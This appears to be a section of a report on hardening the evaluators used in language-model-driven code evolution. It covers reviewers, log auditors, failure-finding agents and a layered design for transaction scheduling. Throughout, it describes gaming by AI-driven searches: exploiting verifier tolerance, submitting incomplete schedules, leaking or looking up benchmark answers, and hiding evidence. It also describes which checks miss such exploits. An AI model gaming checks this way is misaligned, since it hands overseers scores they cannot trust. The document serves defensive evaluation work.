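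If the author and reviewer share assumptions, both may treat an exploit as ordinary engineering. For example, Vesper's best packing is about 0.00001 better than ShinkaEvolve's strict packing, a lead so small that the verifier's tolerance of one millionth could explain it. A program that uses the permitted tolerance looks like normal code, so a reviewer has little reason to flag it.

A reviewer from another company would help only if it made different mistakes. The switch from scores to comparisons that Dharna and colleagues describe would not help, because a reviewer has to decide whether a single program exploits the evaluator.

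A reviewer can also read the full record of a run instead of only the finished code. *Evo-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models improve the software around an AI agent, such as its prompts and tools. The improving model can see the expected answers and use the web, so it could pass answers to the agent or look them up online. Blocking the web would make some tasks impossible, and searching the logs for suspicious patterns was not reliable enough.

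*Evo-Bench* uses an auditor based on OpenAI's Codex to read the complete logs of every run. The auditor checks whether protected information reached the agent and whether anyone searched for benchmark answers or tried to hide evidence. The researchers set the affected scores to zero and recalculated the averages. This can catch a looked-up answer that leaves no trace in the final code. However, an audit after the run corrects only the reported result, not the search itself, which may already have built on the affected candidates.

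### Tests that look for failures

An evaluator with a fixed set of workloads also misses failures that occur only on others. *AIChilles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to look for valid workloads on which an evolved program does worse than the human-written program it replaced, whether by crashing, taking much longer, using much more memory, or returning a worse solution. The agents found 49 such weaknesses in 30 evolved programs, and 25 of the weaknesses were longer running times. One load balancer assigned extra copies of experts in batches of 20 and crashed when a model had only eight experts.

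The researchers then tried two remedies in new searches. The first was a prompt that warned the model about the four kinds of weakness. The second ran 100 rounds of testing on every candidate, gave it a score of −100 if a test found a weakness, and showed the model the workload that exposed it. The table gives the gain over the human-written program, calculated from the study's scores.

| Task | Ordinary search | With warnings | Weaknesses left after warnings | With tests |
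|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 49.8% | 16.9% | Time, memory | 3.9% |
| Prism | 19.9% | 10.6% | Time, solution quality | 0% |
| Load balancing | 11.9% | 8.7% | Time | 21.4% |
| Reordering tables for language models | 5.5% | 6.1% | Crashes or invalid results | 2.9% |
| Cloudcast | −0.1% | −0.1% | Crashes or invalid results | −0.1% |

Every task still had at least one weakness despite the warnings, while the tests found none in the final programs. Zhou and colleagues emphasize that the gains shrank, although load balancing did better with the tests than without them.

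The lost gains may have been real. A candidate fails if it does worse than the human-written program on a single valid workload, even if it does better on nearly all the others. A company that never runs the failing workload might prefer the rejected program. The clean result is also similar to a held-in score, because it comes from the same tool that the search had to satisfy. A different tool might still find weaknesses.

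### A worked design for transaction scheduling

An evaluator can combine these measures for the transaction-scheduling task, which has three workloads of 100 transactions each. The candidate runs in its own process with a time limit and no network access. It receives a copy of one workload and returns only a list of 100 numbers giving the order. The evaluator then simulates that order on its own copy of the workload and measures how long the schedule takes.

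The gate requires the list to contain every number from 1 to 100 exactly once. The benchmark's own check tested only whether the list was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained, so a list with a single transaction passed. The evaluator generates the scored workloads after the candidate's code is final, and the search has access to only a few samples in the same format.

An alarm can flag times that are impossibly short. In the simulator that Cheng and colleagues used, each operation takes one unit of time, and two transactions can't write to the same record at once. Suppose that in each workload 60 transactions write to the busiest record. Any complete schedule then takes at least 60 units per workload, or 180 across all three. AdaEvolve's schedule of three transactions took 46 units and would set off the alarm. OpenEvolve's incomplete schedule took 200 units, so only the gate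 would catch it.

Any candidate that sets off the alarm or beats the best score so far goes into quarantine, outside the parent pool. It leaves quarantine only if a second, independently written simulator gives the same score and a reviewing agent finds no exploit. As in the IBM audit, only a few candidates per run should need these checks. At the end, a person reads the winning program.

| Layer | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
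|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process that returns only an order | False reports, changes to the timer or simulator | Missing transactions | Excludes schedulers that merge or split transactions |
| Gate | Missing or repeated transactions | Orders stored for known workloads | Excludes schedulers that postpone a transaction to the next batch |
| Hidden workloads | Stored orders | Errors in the simulator | Noisier scores, and a bias against specialists for recurring workloads |
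| Alarm | Impossibly short times | Exploits with plausible scores | Someone has to prove the bound |
| Quarantine | Errors in one simulator, exploits the reviewer recognizes | Errors that both simulators share, the reviewer's blind spots | Delays real breakthroughs and may reject strange but valid programs |
| Human reading | Exploits that nobody anticipated | Subtle faults in long programs | Hours of work, and a bias toward code that is easy to follow |

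Running the quickest checks first saves computing time. In Poudel and colleagues' longest search, only about 12% of the proposed programs passed the early checks, which cut the computing time spent on evaluation to about an eighth.

The last layer, reading the winning program, gets harder as the program gets longer. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the human-written policy for Prism had 45 lines, while one evolved replacement had 456. Limiting program length, or adding a small penalty for each line, would make the winner easier to read and discourage stored answers, but it might also exclude good programs. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments with GEPA, GPT-5 wrote programs three to four times as long as Gemini 3 Pro's on tasks that combined several techniques, and it did better on those tasks.

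The team can test the whole design before the search starts by submitting known-bad programs, such as ones that return an empty list, omit a tenth of the transactions, or try to change the timer. It should also submit valid but unusual schedulers to see whether any layer rejects them. If the team plants 30 exploits and the layers catch them all, the true miss rate for exploits of that kind is probably below 10%. The test can't measure the miss rate for exploits the team hasn't thought of.
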